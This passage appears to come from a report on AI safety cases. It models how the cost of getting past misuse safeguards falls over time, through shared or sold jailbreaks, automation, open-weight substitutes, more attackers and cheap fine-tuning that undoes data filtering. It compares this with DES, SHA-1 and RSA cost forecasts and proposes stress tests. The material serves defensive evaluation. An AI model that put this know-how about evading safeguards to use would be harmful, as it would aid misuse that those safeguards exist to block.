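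Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. RAND's example price for a way of breaking into a browser was $500,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since an exploit for a flaw with a published fix becomes useless once people update, and $500,000 presumably buys a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about. But an intruder who acts before the target installs the fix needs only the cheaper kind. A developer whose safety case relies on the price of unknown flaws should also check how quickly its own staff install updates.

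### Other routes to the same capability

An attacker who wants a capability will take the cheapest route to it. If the routes cost C₁(*t*), C₂(*t*) and so on at date *t*, the relevant cost is

C(*t*) = min{C₁(*t*), C₂(*t*), …}.

A developer can raise C₁ from $15,000 to $150,000 without any effect on C, if a second route costs $200.

The second route sometimes leads to the same model. AISI warns that fine-tuning services, and interfaces that lack some of the safeguards, may introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix. If a business customer offers the model through an app without the developer's classifier, premise 1 is false.

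When the second route is a different model, all three premises about the guarded system can still be true, and a safety case that claims only low uplift may still hold. But if the developer has promised to keep attackers from getting the capability, *c* has to be the cost of getting it from any source, and premise 2 fails as soon as someone else offers it for less.

Attackers can instead use another company's hosted model. The *AI Security Leaderboard* found that the cost of breaking frontier models varied more than a hundredfold, and warned that attackers could "shop around". Switching helps them only if the poorly protected model is capable enough for their task, so a reviewer should compare the models' dangerous capabilities as well as the cost of jailbreaking them.

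The other substitute is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Monitoring, classifiers and bans work only while the developer controls access, and AISI notes that basic techniques cheaply remove a model's trained refusals. The cost of defeating safeguards is then close to zero, so the safety case depends mainly on how long attackers have to wait for an open-weight model as capable as the guarded one.

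AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing their release dates with those of closed models that performed about as well. Epoch AI instead measures the gap in points on an index that combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

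| Estimate | Capability | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, for models released from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The table suggests that the developer of a leading model has well under a year before a comparable model is available without safeguards. It doesn't establish whether that delay is shrinking, because the two organisations use different tests. AISI points out that the cyber figures are not direct evidence about biology or chemistry.

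Some official test results are more reassuring. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 nevertheless outperformed GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work.

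These findings are compatible with a short delay because the frontier is moving so fast that a large gap in capability takes only a few months to close. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks only about half as long or less. AISI cautions that past delays don't predict whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

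Open-weight models are often cheaper to run as well. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In another comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, and the actual cost of computation may differ.

Attackers could also train an equivalent model themselves. AISI observes that the cost of developing a model with a fixed level of capability has historically fallen quickly, and concludes that safeguards on the leading models can delay cheap and widespread misuse but can't prevent it for good. Society can prepare during this delay, which some researchers call an "adaptation buffer". Delaying misuse is a reasonable aim for a safeguard, but a safety case that relies on the delay has to state how long it will last and what defenders will do in the meantime.

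### More people trying

Before release, only the red team and a few invited testers can attack the system. Afterwards any user can, and this affects two premises.

First, a larger population is more likely to include someone willing to pay for an attack. Suppose one user in 100,000 would spend $10,000 or more to get past the safeguard. The chance that at least one of them is present is about 1% among 1,000 trial users and 63% among 100,000 users. Among a million users it is almost certain, with ten expected. Growth in the number of users can therefore take premise 3 from probably true to almost certainly false, even if no individual becomes more determined.

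A larger population also finds cheap attacks sooner. Suppose a single attacker would spend $100,000 on average to find a jailbreak, and every dollar spent has the same chance of success. If 100 people search separately, together they still spend about $100,000 before the first success, but that is only $1,000 each. A group of hobbyists can therefore find a jailbreak that none of them could afford to find alone. Once the person who finds it shares it, premise 2 fails for everyone.

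The evidence for this mechanism is mostly indirect. *AI Security Leaderboard* found techniques in forums and chat servers where people share jailbreaks and improve on each other's versions. It also calculated that its 67 building blocks allow more than 100 million combinations, of which it tested 1,500. No red team could test them all, and every additional user who experiments covers a little more of the space. But most users never try to jailbreak anything, and many who do will repeat each other's failures, so the number of users is a poor measure of the amount of searching.

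### What pushes the cost back up

Defenders have made some attacks much more expensive. Expert time rose fortyfold between AISI's two biology tests. Grok 4.3 had 10 universal biology jailbreaks among the expert-assembled candidates in the *AI Security Leaderboard*, while the automated judge recognised none for Grok 4.5. In the other fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The previous versions of Claude and GPT had no universal jailbreaks either.

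AISI attributes such improvements mostly to companies' investment, and warns that a more capable system may even be easier to attack if its developer doesn't improve the defences to match. This is encouraging for developers willing to pay, because they have some control over the cost of an attack. But their safety cases then depend on future security spending, and should openly state the commitment to fund it.

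A developer can also accidentally reduce the computation an attack needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested versions of Tulu 3, an openly available model, from three successive stages of its training. After the first stage, the most efficient type of attack needed 52.4 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests. That fell to 40.9 trillion after the second stage and 25.7 trillion after the last. A developer that tested only the first version would have overestimated the computation needed to attack the released model by a factor of two.

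Patches are the strongest defense against reuse because they can make a known attack useless overnight. In the formula for the cost per user, a patch limits *n*, the number of people who use the attack before it stops working. If the developer patches the $100,000 jailbreak after 50 people have bought it, the seller must charge each buyer $2,000 to break even. To keep the break-even price at $10,000 or more, the developer has to patch it before an eleventh person buys it. That may be possible when a seller advertises openly, but it is hardly possible when a small group shares the attack in private.

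A quick patch also matters when the finder gives the jailbreak away. The jailbreak is still free, but the patch can cut off attackers before they have all the answers they need. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a misuse attempt takes more than two weeks, so a patch within 24 hours would interrupt most attempts. It would do little against someone who needs only a few answers. Attackers may also adapt the idea behind the patched jailbreak, and nobody can patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

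A developer therefore can't conclude that premise 2 holds just because the red team is taking longer to find attacks. The red team may need twice as long to find a new attack while other people copy an old one or use another model. The table lists what to look for in each case.

| Mechanism | Premise it breaks | Gradual or sudden | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 2, for everyone after the finder | Sudden | A working jailbreak for sale or on a forum; similar attacks from unrelated accounts |
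| Automation | 2; also 3 if the case measures patience in hours | Sudden when a program spreads | Very large numbers of blocked queries; waves of new accounts |
| Cheaper and more capable tools | 2 | Gradual, with jumps when new models appear | Price cuts and better scores on cyber tests; often no sign of a better private scaffold |
| Substitutes | 1 if the same model is available without the safeguard; 2 if the case promises to deny attackers the capability; none if it claims only low uplift | Sudden, at a release | An open-weight or badly protected model that matches the guarded one on the relevant tests |
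| More attackers | 3; also 2 once somebody finds and shares a cheap method | Gradual, with jumps after publicity or wider access | More users, flagged requests and reported jailbreaks |

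## Estimating how long the threshold will hold

Since attacks get cheaper in all these ways, anyone writing a safety case needs to estimate when attackers will be able to afford an attack. The simplest forecast assumes that the cost falls at a steady rate.

### A steady decline

Let C and W again be the lowest cost of an attack and the most that any relevant attacker will spend, both as of today. The threshold has to lie between them. As C falls, the developer can lower the threshold, but not to W or below, so once C reaches W no threshold works. If C halves every *h* months and W stays the same, this happens after

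time left = *h* × log₂(C/W).

The logarithm is the number of times C can halve before it reaches W. If the cheapest attack costs $1 million and W is $30,000, C can halve about 5.06 times. That takes about 30 months if *h* is 6 and about 15 months if *h* is 3.

W can grow as well. If it doubles every *g* months, the gap closes from both sides, and

time left = log₂(C/W) / (1/*h* + 1/*g*).

With *h* = 6 and *g* = 12, the $1 million attack becomes affordable after 20 months.

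If the developer doesn't intend to move the threshold, the first formula works with the threshold in place of W. In the example register entry, the attack costs $15,000 and the threshold is $10,000, which leaves 3.5 months at *h* = 6 and 1.8 months at *h* = 3. The entry's three-month expiry date is therefore too late if costs fall at the faster rate.

An error in *h* usually changes the forecast more than an error in C. In the 20-month example, if the red team's estimate of C is twice the true value, the forecast is 4 months too long. If *h* is actually 3 months instead of 6, the threshold will hold for only 12 months. *h* is also harder to measure. *The Price of Progress* estimates that AI performance gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, which corresponds to a halving time of 3.6 to 5.2 months. Epoch AI's range of 9 to 900 times a year corresponds to 1.2 to 3.8 months.

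As in the earlier breakdown of a $15,000 attack, these rates apply only to spending on computation. If $40,000 of the $1 million pays for skilled labour, the total can't fall to $30,000 until somebody automates that work, and then most of the $40,000 disappears at once. The formula doesn't account for the delay or the sudden drop.

### Sudden breaks

The cost of an attack can also drop suddenly, for example when somebody publishes a universal jailbreak. The simplest way to include such breaks in the estimate is to assume a constant hazard, meaning that each month has the same chance *q* of a break if none has happened yet. The chance of no break in *t* months is then (1 − *q*)ᵗ. At 2% a month, the chance of no break in 20 months is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

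| Chance of a break each month | None in 12 months | None in 20 months | None in 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 82% | 74% |
| 2% | 78% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 54% | 36% | 21% |

A larger margin doesn't help against a break that makes attacks free. Raising C from $1 million to $10 million adds 13 months to the 20-month forecast, but if the chance of a break is 2% a month, the chance of one in the first 20 months is still one in three. A developer who wants to be 90% sure that no break will occur before the safety case is renewed has to renew it after 5 months, however expensive the attack is today.

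The 2% monthly hazard is an assumption, and a developer can't easily replace it with a measurement. If a safeguard has gone 12 months without a break, the developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, only hazards above about 22% a month. Ruling out hazards above 2% would take 148 months without a break, or more than 12 years. A developer could pool the records of 15 similar safeguards over 10 months, but this works only if they fail independently, and they don't if the same jailbreak works on several of them. The hazard is also unlikely to be constant, since more people attack a system after its release. An author should therefore show the result for several hazards and say who chose them.

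### Security level in bits

Cryptographers have published forecasts of attack costs since the 1970s, and enough time has passed to check some of them. They measure the effort of an attack in bits. *Key Lengths*, Lenstra's handbook chapter on choosing the size of cryptographic keys, defines a system as having security level λ if a successful attack takes an effort of about 2^λ. For a cipher with no weakness, this is the effort of trying every λ-bit key. Each extra bit doubles the effort, and ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand. If an attack costs $1 million and attackers will spend $30,000, the margin is about 5 bits.

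The level stays the same when computers become cheaper, but the cost in dollars falls. Lenstra measures this cost in dollar-days, the price of the equipment multiplied by the number of days it runs, because a machine that is twice as large finishes in half the time. He assumes that the cost of a fixed amount of work halves every 18 months. He also takes 56 bits in 1982 as adequate for commercial purposes, so a cipher of level λ stays adequate until the year

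*y* = 1982 + 1.5 × (λ − 56).

This is again the formula for the time left, with *h* equal to 18 months. For a level of 80 bits, it gives the year 2018. Lenstra thinks it would "stretch the imagination" to use the formula beyond about 2050.

### DES: a forecast about cheaper hardware

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government published in 1977, used 56-bit keys. Before the standard was final, the National Bureau of Standards' *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology* (1976) recorded a dispute about the cost of trying every key. Whitfield Diffie presented his and Martin Hellman's design for a $20 million machine that would find keys for about $5,000 each. They expected the cost per key to fall to perhaps $50 within ten years. The workshop's participants estimated that such a machine would cost $72 million, would not be ready before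 1990, and had a 10 to 20% chance of success.

The table converts these and later estimates into dollar-days.

| Estimate | Machine | Average time per key | Dollar-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | $20 million | 10 hours | 8.3 million |
| National Bureau of Standards, 1976 | $72 million | 10 hours | 30 million |
| A 1980 estimate | $50 million | 2 days | 100 million |
| A design by Michael Wiener, 1993 | $1 million | 3.5 hours | 150,000 |
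| A group of seven cryptographers and computer scientists, 1996 | $300,000 | 3 hours | 38,000 |
| Machine built in 1998 | $130,000 | Days | A few hundred thousand |

The 1996 figures come from *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996), which put the cost per key at $38 with custom chips, assuming that the owner kept the machine busy for three years. Diffie and Hellman had been right about how far the cost would fall, but the fall took about twenty years instead of ten. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, settled the argument in 1998 with a machine that found a key in days. Lenstra gives its cost as $130,000. The machine needed more dollar-days than the 1996 design, probably because designs on paper leave out much of the engineering.

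None of this fall in cost came from a better method of attack. Researchers did find mathematical shortcuts, but Wiener (1994), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, still considered trying every key the most practical attack. DES is therefore close to an ideal case for a steady decline, yet the rate is uncertain even in hindsight. The cost halved every 17 months if measured from the 1980 estimate to the 1996 one, but every 31 months if measured from Diffie and Hellman's estimate.

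The type of equipment mattered as much as the date. In 1996, finding a key cost $5,000 with reprogrammable chips that anyone could buy, and $38 with custom ones. Pricing the attack with the wrong chips would have put the estimate off by a factor of 130, equal to about ten years of progress if costs halve every 18 months. The workshop's summary had a similar problem. It mentioned only machines that could try every key in about a day, although the report also described a set of machines that would take three months, cost $13.5 million and be ready by 1982, with a 60% chance of success.

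### SHA-1: a forecast that left out better methods

SHA-1 is a hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a file. Digital signatures rely on these fingerprints, so a signature is worthless if someone can make two different files with the same fingerprint (a collision). SHA-1's fingerprints have 160 bits, so finding a collision without a shortcut takes about 2⁸⁰ steps.

In 2005, researchers published an attack on SHA-1 that needed 2⁶⁹ steps, a reduction by a factor of 2,048. With hardware costs halving every 18 months, it would have taken 16 years for an attack to become that much cheaper through hardware alone. Under the formula for adequate protection, the new attack moves the date when SHA-1 stops being adequate from 2018 back to 2001, four years before the attack was published. The attack was still too expensive for anyone to carry out at the time.

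Schneier's *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, a blog post of October 2012, contains a forecast by Jesse Walker of Intel. Walker started from a newer attack that needed about 2⁶⁰ steps, priced it at the rental cost of ordinary servers, and halved the cost every 18 months. The figures for 2017 and 2020 in this table come from applying his method to years he didn't list.

| Year | 2012 forecast | Later estimate or result |
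|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 (estimate) |
| 2017 | $275,000 | $110,000 to $560,000 for the more expensive of two stages |
| 2020 | $69,000 | $11,000 |

The 2015 estimate, reported in Threatpost's *Practical SHA-1 Collision Months, Not Years, Away*, assumed that attackers would rent graphics processors. Walker had left these out of his estimate, and warned that they made the move away from SHA-1 more urgent than it appeared from his figures. Schneier told Threatpost that the old forecast had allowed for cheaper hardware but not for improvements in the attack, which are "not predictable".

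Researchers found the first SHA-1 collision in February 2017. The range in the table reflects the difference between list prices for graphics processors and the lowest rental prices. Schneier (2017), in *SHA-1 Collision Found*, called the 2012 forecast "pretty accurate". It was, but partly by luck, because three large errors nearly cancelled out. Walker had assumed about 64 times too much computation for each step of SHA-1, which made the forecast too high. He had also assumed that servers were about ten times as powerful as the ones Amazon rented out at that price, which made it too low. Readers had pointed out both errors under the original post. The real attack also took almost nine times as many steps as Walker had assumed, which again made the forecast too low.

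By 2020, a SHA-1 collision cost attackers $11,000, according to Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles*. Their improved attack needed only about an eleventh of the work on the same graphics processor, which explains the whole fall from $110,000. Measured from $560,000, the fall also includes a factor of between four and five from cheaper computation.

From 1995 to 2020, better methods removed about 19 of SHA-1's 80 bits of security. At Lenstra's rate, cheaper hardware had the effect of removing about 17 more. More than half of the improvement in methods came in a single step in 2005, which a smooth curve fitted to the earlier years would not have predicted.

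Leurent and Peyrin also carried out a more dangerous attack, in which the attacker chooses how each of the two files begins. They estimated it would cost $45,000 but paid $75,000, partly because rental prices were higher at the time. They used it to transfer a signature from their own identity certificate to one in another person's name. This attack cost about four times as much as a plain collision, and its cost is the one that matters to anyone who relies on signatures.

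### RSA-2048: a falling estimate for a machine nobody has built

RSA-2048 protects data with a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who finds the primes can read the data. Finding them takes an ordinary computer about 2¹¹² operations, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026). A large quantum computer could find them with far fewer operations, but today's devices have only hundreds to a few thousand qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer.

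Researchers therefore estimate how many qubits an attack would need. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the 2010 estimate at about a billion. Gidney and Ekerå estimated 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), and Gidney reduced this to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025). From 2010 to 2025, the estimate halved every 18 months on average.

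Better algorithms and error correction explain most of this fall, and more favourable assumptions about the hardware may explain the rest. Cheaper hardware can't explain it, because nobody has built the machine. The latest estimates depend heavily on assumptions about the hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) reduces the requirement to 100,000 qubits. But *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that this design must connect its qubits in a pattern even harder to build than one that nobody has yet demonstrated in superconducting devices. The computation would also take nearly a month.

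The estimated number of qubits needed for the attack fell by a factor of 200 between 2019 and 2026, from 20 million to 100,000, but the running time rose from 8 hours to 30 days. The total therefore fell only from 6.7 million qubit-days to 3 million, a factor of about 2. The number of qubits is the better guide to when the first attack will be possible, since the main obstacle is building a large enough machine, while qubit-days better indicate how many keys the machine's owner could break afterwards. A safety case likewise needs to choose between estimating the cost of a first success and the cost of each use.

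### Margins, expiry dates and early retirement

Cryptographers have no good way to predict better methods of attack. Lenstra notes that these methods need not appear at a steady rate, but assumes that future progress will resemble past progress. In practice, cryptographers also protect themselves in other ways.

One way to make the threshold last is to start with a large margin. In 1996, Blaze and colleagues thought that 75-bit keys were enough against an intelligence agency with $300 million to spend. For data that had to stay secret for 20 years, they recommended at least 90 bits, mainly to allow for faster computers. The extra 15 bits make an attack about 33,000 times as expensive. They made no allowance for shortcuts, and added that many cryptographers would recommend keys at least twice as long as such calculations require.

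The author of an AI safety case can calculate the necessary margin by turning the formula for the time left around. To last *N* months, the case needs

C/W = 2^(*N*/*h* + *N*/*g*).

With *h* = 6 and *g* = 12, the attack has to cost 8 times W for the case to last one year and 64 times W for it to last two. If W is $30,000, the attack has to cost $240,000 for the case to last a year. Supporting that figure with a failed search would take a red team budget of about $720,000, because a failed search only supports an attack cost of a third of what was spent on it. For the case to also survive one improvement as large as the one of 2005, the attack would have to cost 2,048 times as much, or about $490 million. No developer could demonstrate that, so a safety case for an AI system has to rely on short periods of validity instead.

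Cryptographers also publish dates in advance. The US government was supposed to review DES every five years, and Lenstra's formula lets anyone calculate how long a given level of security should last. A published date makes it harder for an organisation to keep using a system just because replacing it is inconvenient.

The third practice is to retire a system before anyone breaks it. The US standards body NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and prohibited it for digital signatures at the end of 2013, more than three years before the first collision. By Walker's forecast, a collision would still have cost more than $1 million when the prohibition took effect.

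Many users ignored the schedule. In 2020, Leurent and Peyrin found that an older version of a widely used encryption program still signed with SHA-1 by default, and that people could still buy SHA-1 certificates. They blame the cost of replacing SHA-1, the difficulty of exploiting plain collisions, and the fact that nobody had produced a collision for a decade. Diffie (1998) had similarly predicted, in his foreword to the EFF's account of its machine, that people would go on using DES "whatever its shortcomings" because they had invested so much in it. The use of SHA-1 fell because web browsers began to reject its certificates. An expiry date works best when something stops working on that date, as when a developer's access controls close automatically unless somebody renews the safety case.

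### Where the comparison with AI safeguards is weak

An attack on a cipher is well defined, because anyone can check whether a key is correct, and trying one key was the same task in 1998 as in 1976. For an AI safeguard, evaluators have to judge whether an answer is harmful enough to count, and they have no agreed unit for the effort an attack takes. A developer can't calculate *h* from two red team reports unless both used the same method. Even bits are an inexact unit. Leurent and Peyrin rate the 2017 attack on SHA-1 at 2⁶¹ steps on an ordinary processor and 2⁶⁴·⁷ on a graphics processor, which is 13 times as many.

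Cryptographers also get more warning. They studied DES and SHA-1 in public for decades, and 12 years passed between the theoretical attack on SHA-1 and the first collision. A jailbreak usually works on the day somebody describes it. Cryptographic attacks also stay expensive after publication, because each new DES key or SHA-1 collision takes a fresh computation, whereas anyone can copy a universal jailbreak. Sudden breaks therefore deserve more weight in a forecast for an AI safeguard than the steady decline in attack cost does.

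In the developer's favour, a company can repair a safeguard every week, while replacing a cipher takes years. If repairs double the cost of an attack every *p* months, the formula becomes

time left = log₂(C/W) / (1/*h* + 1/*g* − 1/*p*).

With *h* = 6, *g* = 12 and *p* = 6, the $1 million attack becomes affordable after 61 months instead of 20. If *p* is 4 or less, it never does. These forecasts assume that the developer keeps paying for repairs and that the repairs stop new attacks as well as known ones. A cryptographer can make a cipher 33,000 times stronger at almost no cost by adding 15 bits to the key. A developer can't do the same for the safeguards around a hosted model, because stronger classifiers need more computation and may refuse more legitimate requests.

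Repairs help only while attackers have to use the current version. Somebody who records encrypted data today can wait decades for a cheaper attack, which is why Blaze and colleagues wanted 20 years of protection. Users of a hosted model can't go back to last month's safeguards, but a thief who has copied the weights keeps the old version and can work on removing any protections it still contains for as long as the capability remains useful.

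## Stress-testing the case and repairing it before release

A forecast of this kind gives a developer an expiry date for its safety case, if the estimates behind it are right. Before release, the developer should also find out how far off those estimates could be without changing the conclusion. Four tests can establish most of this, and they take little extra work because they reuse the uplift model and the red team's results.

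The examples use the same invented attackers as before. They make 100 attempts a year and have a mean patience of 30 days. Their project takes 120 days without the assistant, or 20 days plus *E* days of evasion with it. The risk limit is now 0.6 added successes a year instead of 0.5.

### Finding the break-even cost

The first test works backwards from the risk limit to the evasion cost at which the conclusion fails. Without the assistant there are 0.18 successes a year, so the limit allows 0.78 in total. Solving

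100 × 0.1 × e^(−(20 + *E*)/30) = 0.78

gives a break-even cost of about 56 days.

If the red team finds that an attack takes 60 days, the case passes with 0.51 added successes. But the margin is only a factor of 1.06, and a red team's measurement can easily be off by 6%. If the time an attack takes halves every six months, it will also fall below the required 56 days about two weeks after release. A measurement of 100 days is much better, but by the formula for the time left, the case would still last only five months. To last a year, it would need a measurement of 226 days.

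The break-even cost depends on how patient attackers are, so the developer should calculate it for several guesses:

| Mean patience | Break-even evasion cost |
|---|---|
| 15 days | 22 days |
| 30 days | 56 days |
| 60 days | 78 days |

With a measured evasion time of 60 days, the safety case fails if attackers are twice as patient as the developer thinks. With 100 days, it passes in all three rows, because evasion then takes as much time as the assistant saves. As long as the 100-day figure holds, the developer doesn't have to defend a guess about attackers' patience, so reaching it is worth the effort.

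### Removing one safeguard at a time

Next, the developer tests which safeguard the conclusion depends on by removing each in turn and recalculating. Suppose that 60 of the 100 days come from account bans and 40 from classifiers.

| Safeguards left | Days of evasion | Added successes per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 0 | Pass |
| Bans only | 60 | 0.51 | Pass |
| Classifiers only | 40 | 1.17 | Fail |
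| Neither | 0 | 4.95 | Fail |

The safety case depends on the bans but would hold without the classifiers. This may surprise a developer that has spent most of its testing budget on the classifiers and evaluated the bans only once.

Simple subtraction can be misleading, though. In the design that Clymer and colleagues describe, the classifiers log the suspicious requests that lead to bans and identify jailbreaks for the daily repairs. Somebody who finds a way past the classifiers probably loses accounts while searching, but anyone who copies a method that the classifiers don't flag keeps theirs. Against those who copy, the bans fail along with the classifiers, so the last row is the correct one. The developer should therefore remove each safeguard together with everything that needs it to work.

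Repairs are harder to test this way. If the red team rarely finds a jailbreak, the developer rarely sees how quickly repairs stop one. Clymer and colleagues suggest editing each jailbreak the red team finds into many variants and giving each variant to a different tester, so that the developer gets many trials of its repairs instead of one.

### A sudden collapse

Unlike a gradual decline, a published universal jailbreak may leave no time to react. Clymer and colleagues simulate this event with imaginary novices who start on random dates and give up after times drawn from the patience distribution. On a chosen day a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on everyone still working progresses as fast as they would with an unguarded assistant. Averaged over many runs, the simulation gives the hypothetical developer three months before risk passes the limit. Clymer and colleagues call the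 developer's one-month response time an arbitrary choice.

The simulation relies on three assumptions:

1. *Once the safeguards fail, the assistant behaves like one that never had any.* This is cautious if anything, because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse.
2. *How fast a person's chance of success grows depends only on their present chance and on which assistant is available.* People who are halfway through keep their progress and then speed up. But some of them may be stuck on a few questions that the safeguards blocked, and they could finish almost at once.
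3. *The jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt, or when.* This is the most doubtful of the three.

The three-month figure comes from one set of parameters, and a developer has to redo the calculation with its own. In the worked example, evasion takes 100 days before the collapse and no time afterwards. Suppose that, after the collapse, someone halfway through the 120-day project needs 10 more days instead of 60, and that the jailbreak is useless once the developer has responded.

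| Time until the developer responds | Added successes |
|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.04 |
| 2 weeks | 0.16 |
| 30 days | 0.61 |
| 90 days | 1.4 |

Here a one-month response uses up slightly more than the whole year's allowance. Most of the damage comes from people who had already started when the jailbreak appeared. A two-week response also makes the third assumption irrelevant, because nobody who starts after the jailbreak appears can finish in under 20 days. If the jailbreak attracted ten times as many new attempts, a 30-day response would allow 1.9 added successes, while a two-week response would still allow 0.16.

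None of this helps when the harm takes only days to bring about. If the unguarded project took 3 days instead of 20, the expected number of successes in the first month from newcomers alone would rise from 0.14 to 0.67. Clymer and colleagues accept that a one-month response would be too slow for such harms and leave them as an open problem. A developer in this position can't rely on reacting in time, so it needs a repair that still works after the safeguards fail.

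The response time should come from a drill. It has to include the time the developer takes to notice the jailbreak and the time managers take to agree to an expensive decision, both of which are easy to leave out of a written plan.

### One cause, several failures

When testers remove one safeguard at a time, they assume the others remain as effective as before. A cheap and capable AI agent could weaken several at once by searching for jailbreaks, opening replacement accounts and doing part of the project itself.

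Some evidence suggests that agents are acquiring the relevant skills. The UK AI Security Institute tests whether models could copy themselves across the internet, with tasks such as passing the identity checks that financial services require. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute gives no separate figure for identity checks, and the tasks are simplified versions of real ones, so a developer can't use these results to calculate the price of a verified account. But it can no longer assume that the costs of jailbreaking and of replacing accounts will fall at different times.

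In the worked example, an agent that halves only the time lost to classifiers leaves 80 days of evasion and 0.17 added successes. If it halves only the time lost to bans, 70 days remain and the figure is 0.31. The case passes in both scenarios. If the agent halves both, 50 days remain, the figure is 0.79, and the case fails. If attackers also persist for 45 days on average instead of 30 because they can leave the work to an agent, the figure rises to 1.4.

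A practical way to run this test is to list causes instead of safeguards and record how each one affects every cost in the assumption register. Besides better agents, the list might include an employee who leaks the design of the safeguards, or a seller who bundles jailbreaks with verified accounts. The checklist by Barrett and colleagues also requires the assumptions of separate safety cases to be compatible. For example, the case for a hosted model may assume that nobody can afford to steal the weights, while the case for the security of the weights assumes that thieves will find a jailbreak easier. An improvement in the safeguards against jailbreaks could then make the second assumption false.

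### Who should run the tests

As with the search for defeaters, the people who wrote the safety case should test it first and outsiders last. Barrett and colleagues compare the writer of a safety case to a defence lawyer, whose job is to argue one side as well as possible. This does no harm as long as a prosecutor argues the other side just as hard. Outside reviewers should therefore choose the parameters and the list of causes themselves, because checking only the developer's arithmetic is of little use. In a survey that Barrett and colleagues cite, some experts feared that safety cases would become a "box-checking exercise" without thorough outside evaluation.

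A changed limit can be a sign that somebody built the test to pass. For example, a measured attack effort of 60 days allows 0.51 added successes, which fails under the earlier limit of 0.5 but passes under a limit of 0.6. There may be a good reason for the change, but if the developer made it after seeing the red team's result, a reviewer should use the old limit.

The choice of task can also bias a safety case. Barrett and colleagues warn that a developer who hopes to show that a model can't do something may pick an unusually difficult task. A developer testing safeguards could similarly test only the requests that the classifiers block best. In the removal test, a developer could report only the row in which the classifiers fail and the bans still work.

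It also helps to ask which result would have stopped the release, and whether anyone wrote it down beforehand. If nobody can name such a result, the test was never going to affect the decision. A report that lists no failures is suspicious for a similar reason. Even the case with 100 days of evasion fails when the bans fail, so an honest report on it lists at least that failure and explains why the developer accepts it.

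### Removing the capability

Making the attack more expensive after a failed test leaves the safety case as dependent on cost as it was before. Other repairs reduce that dependence, and the most direct is to make sure the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, so that a jailbreak can't extract it.

Developers can try to make the assistant less useful to attackers by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Suppose this works, and the project takes 60 days with the assistant instead of 20, even without safeguards. The break-even evasion cost then falls from 56 days to 16, and the case survives the loss of either the bans or the classifiers, but not both.

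In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They measured the effect with questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering took less than 1% of the training computation and had no visible effect on unrelated abilities. The usual way to undo a safeguard in a model with public weights is to train it further on the missing subject. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of such training, more than ten times as many as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after training.

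The effect of filtering training data may grow with model size. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about a 30th of the computation, a much smaller effect.

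An attacker may not have to pay much, despite these impressive numbers. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the safeguard in O'Brien and colleagues' model would take less than $100 of computation. They also trained their own models, which predict the properties of proteins, on data without viral proteins. Further training on the missing data restored the lost performance for under $80, even in the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. The price rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models.

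For a model that anyone can download, filtering therefore replaces one cost assumption with another. Whether the new one is better depends on the data. O'Brien and colleagues say the dataset they used in their attacks and its related tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they think collecting suitable data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. That would meet a $10,000 threshold. But only the first attacker has to pay, since anyone can copy a dataset once it exists. For the protein models, most of the relevant data is already public.

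This also shows a gap in Shah and colleagues' definition of complete removal, which compares the cost of restoring a capability with the cost of creating it. A well-filtered model meets this standard automatically because it never had the capability, even though creating the capability may cost only $80. A safety case that relies on removal therefore has to include the cost of creating the capability.

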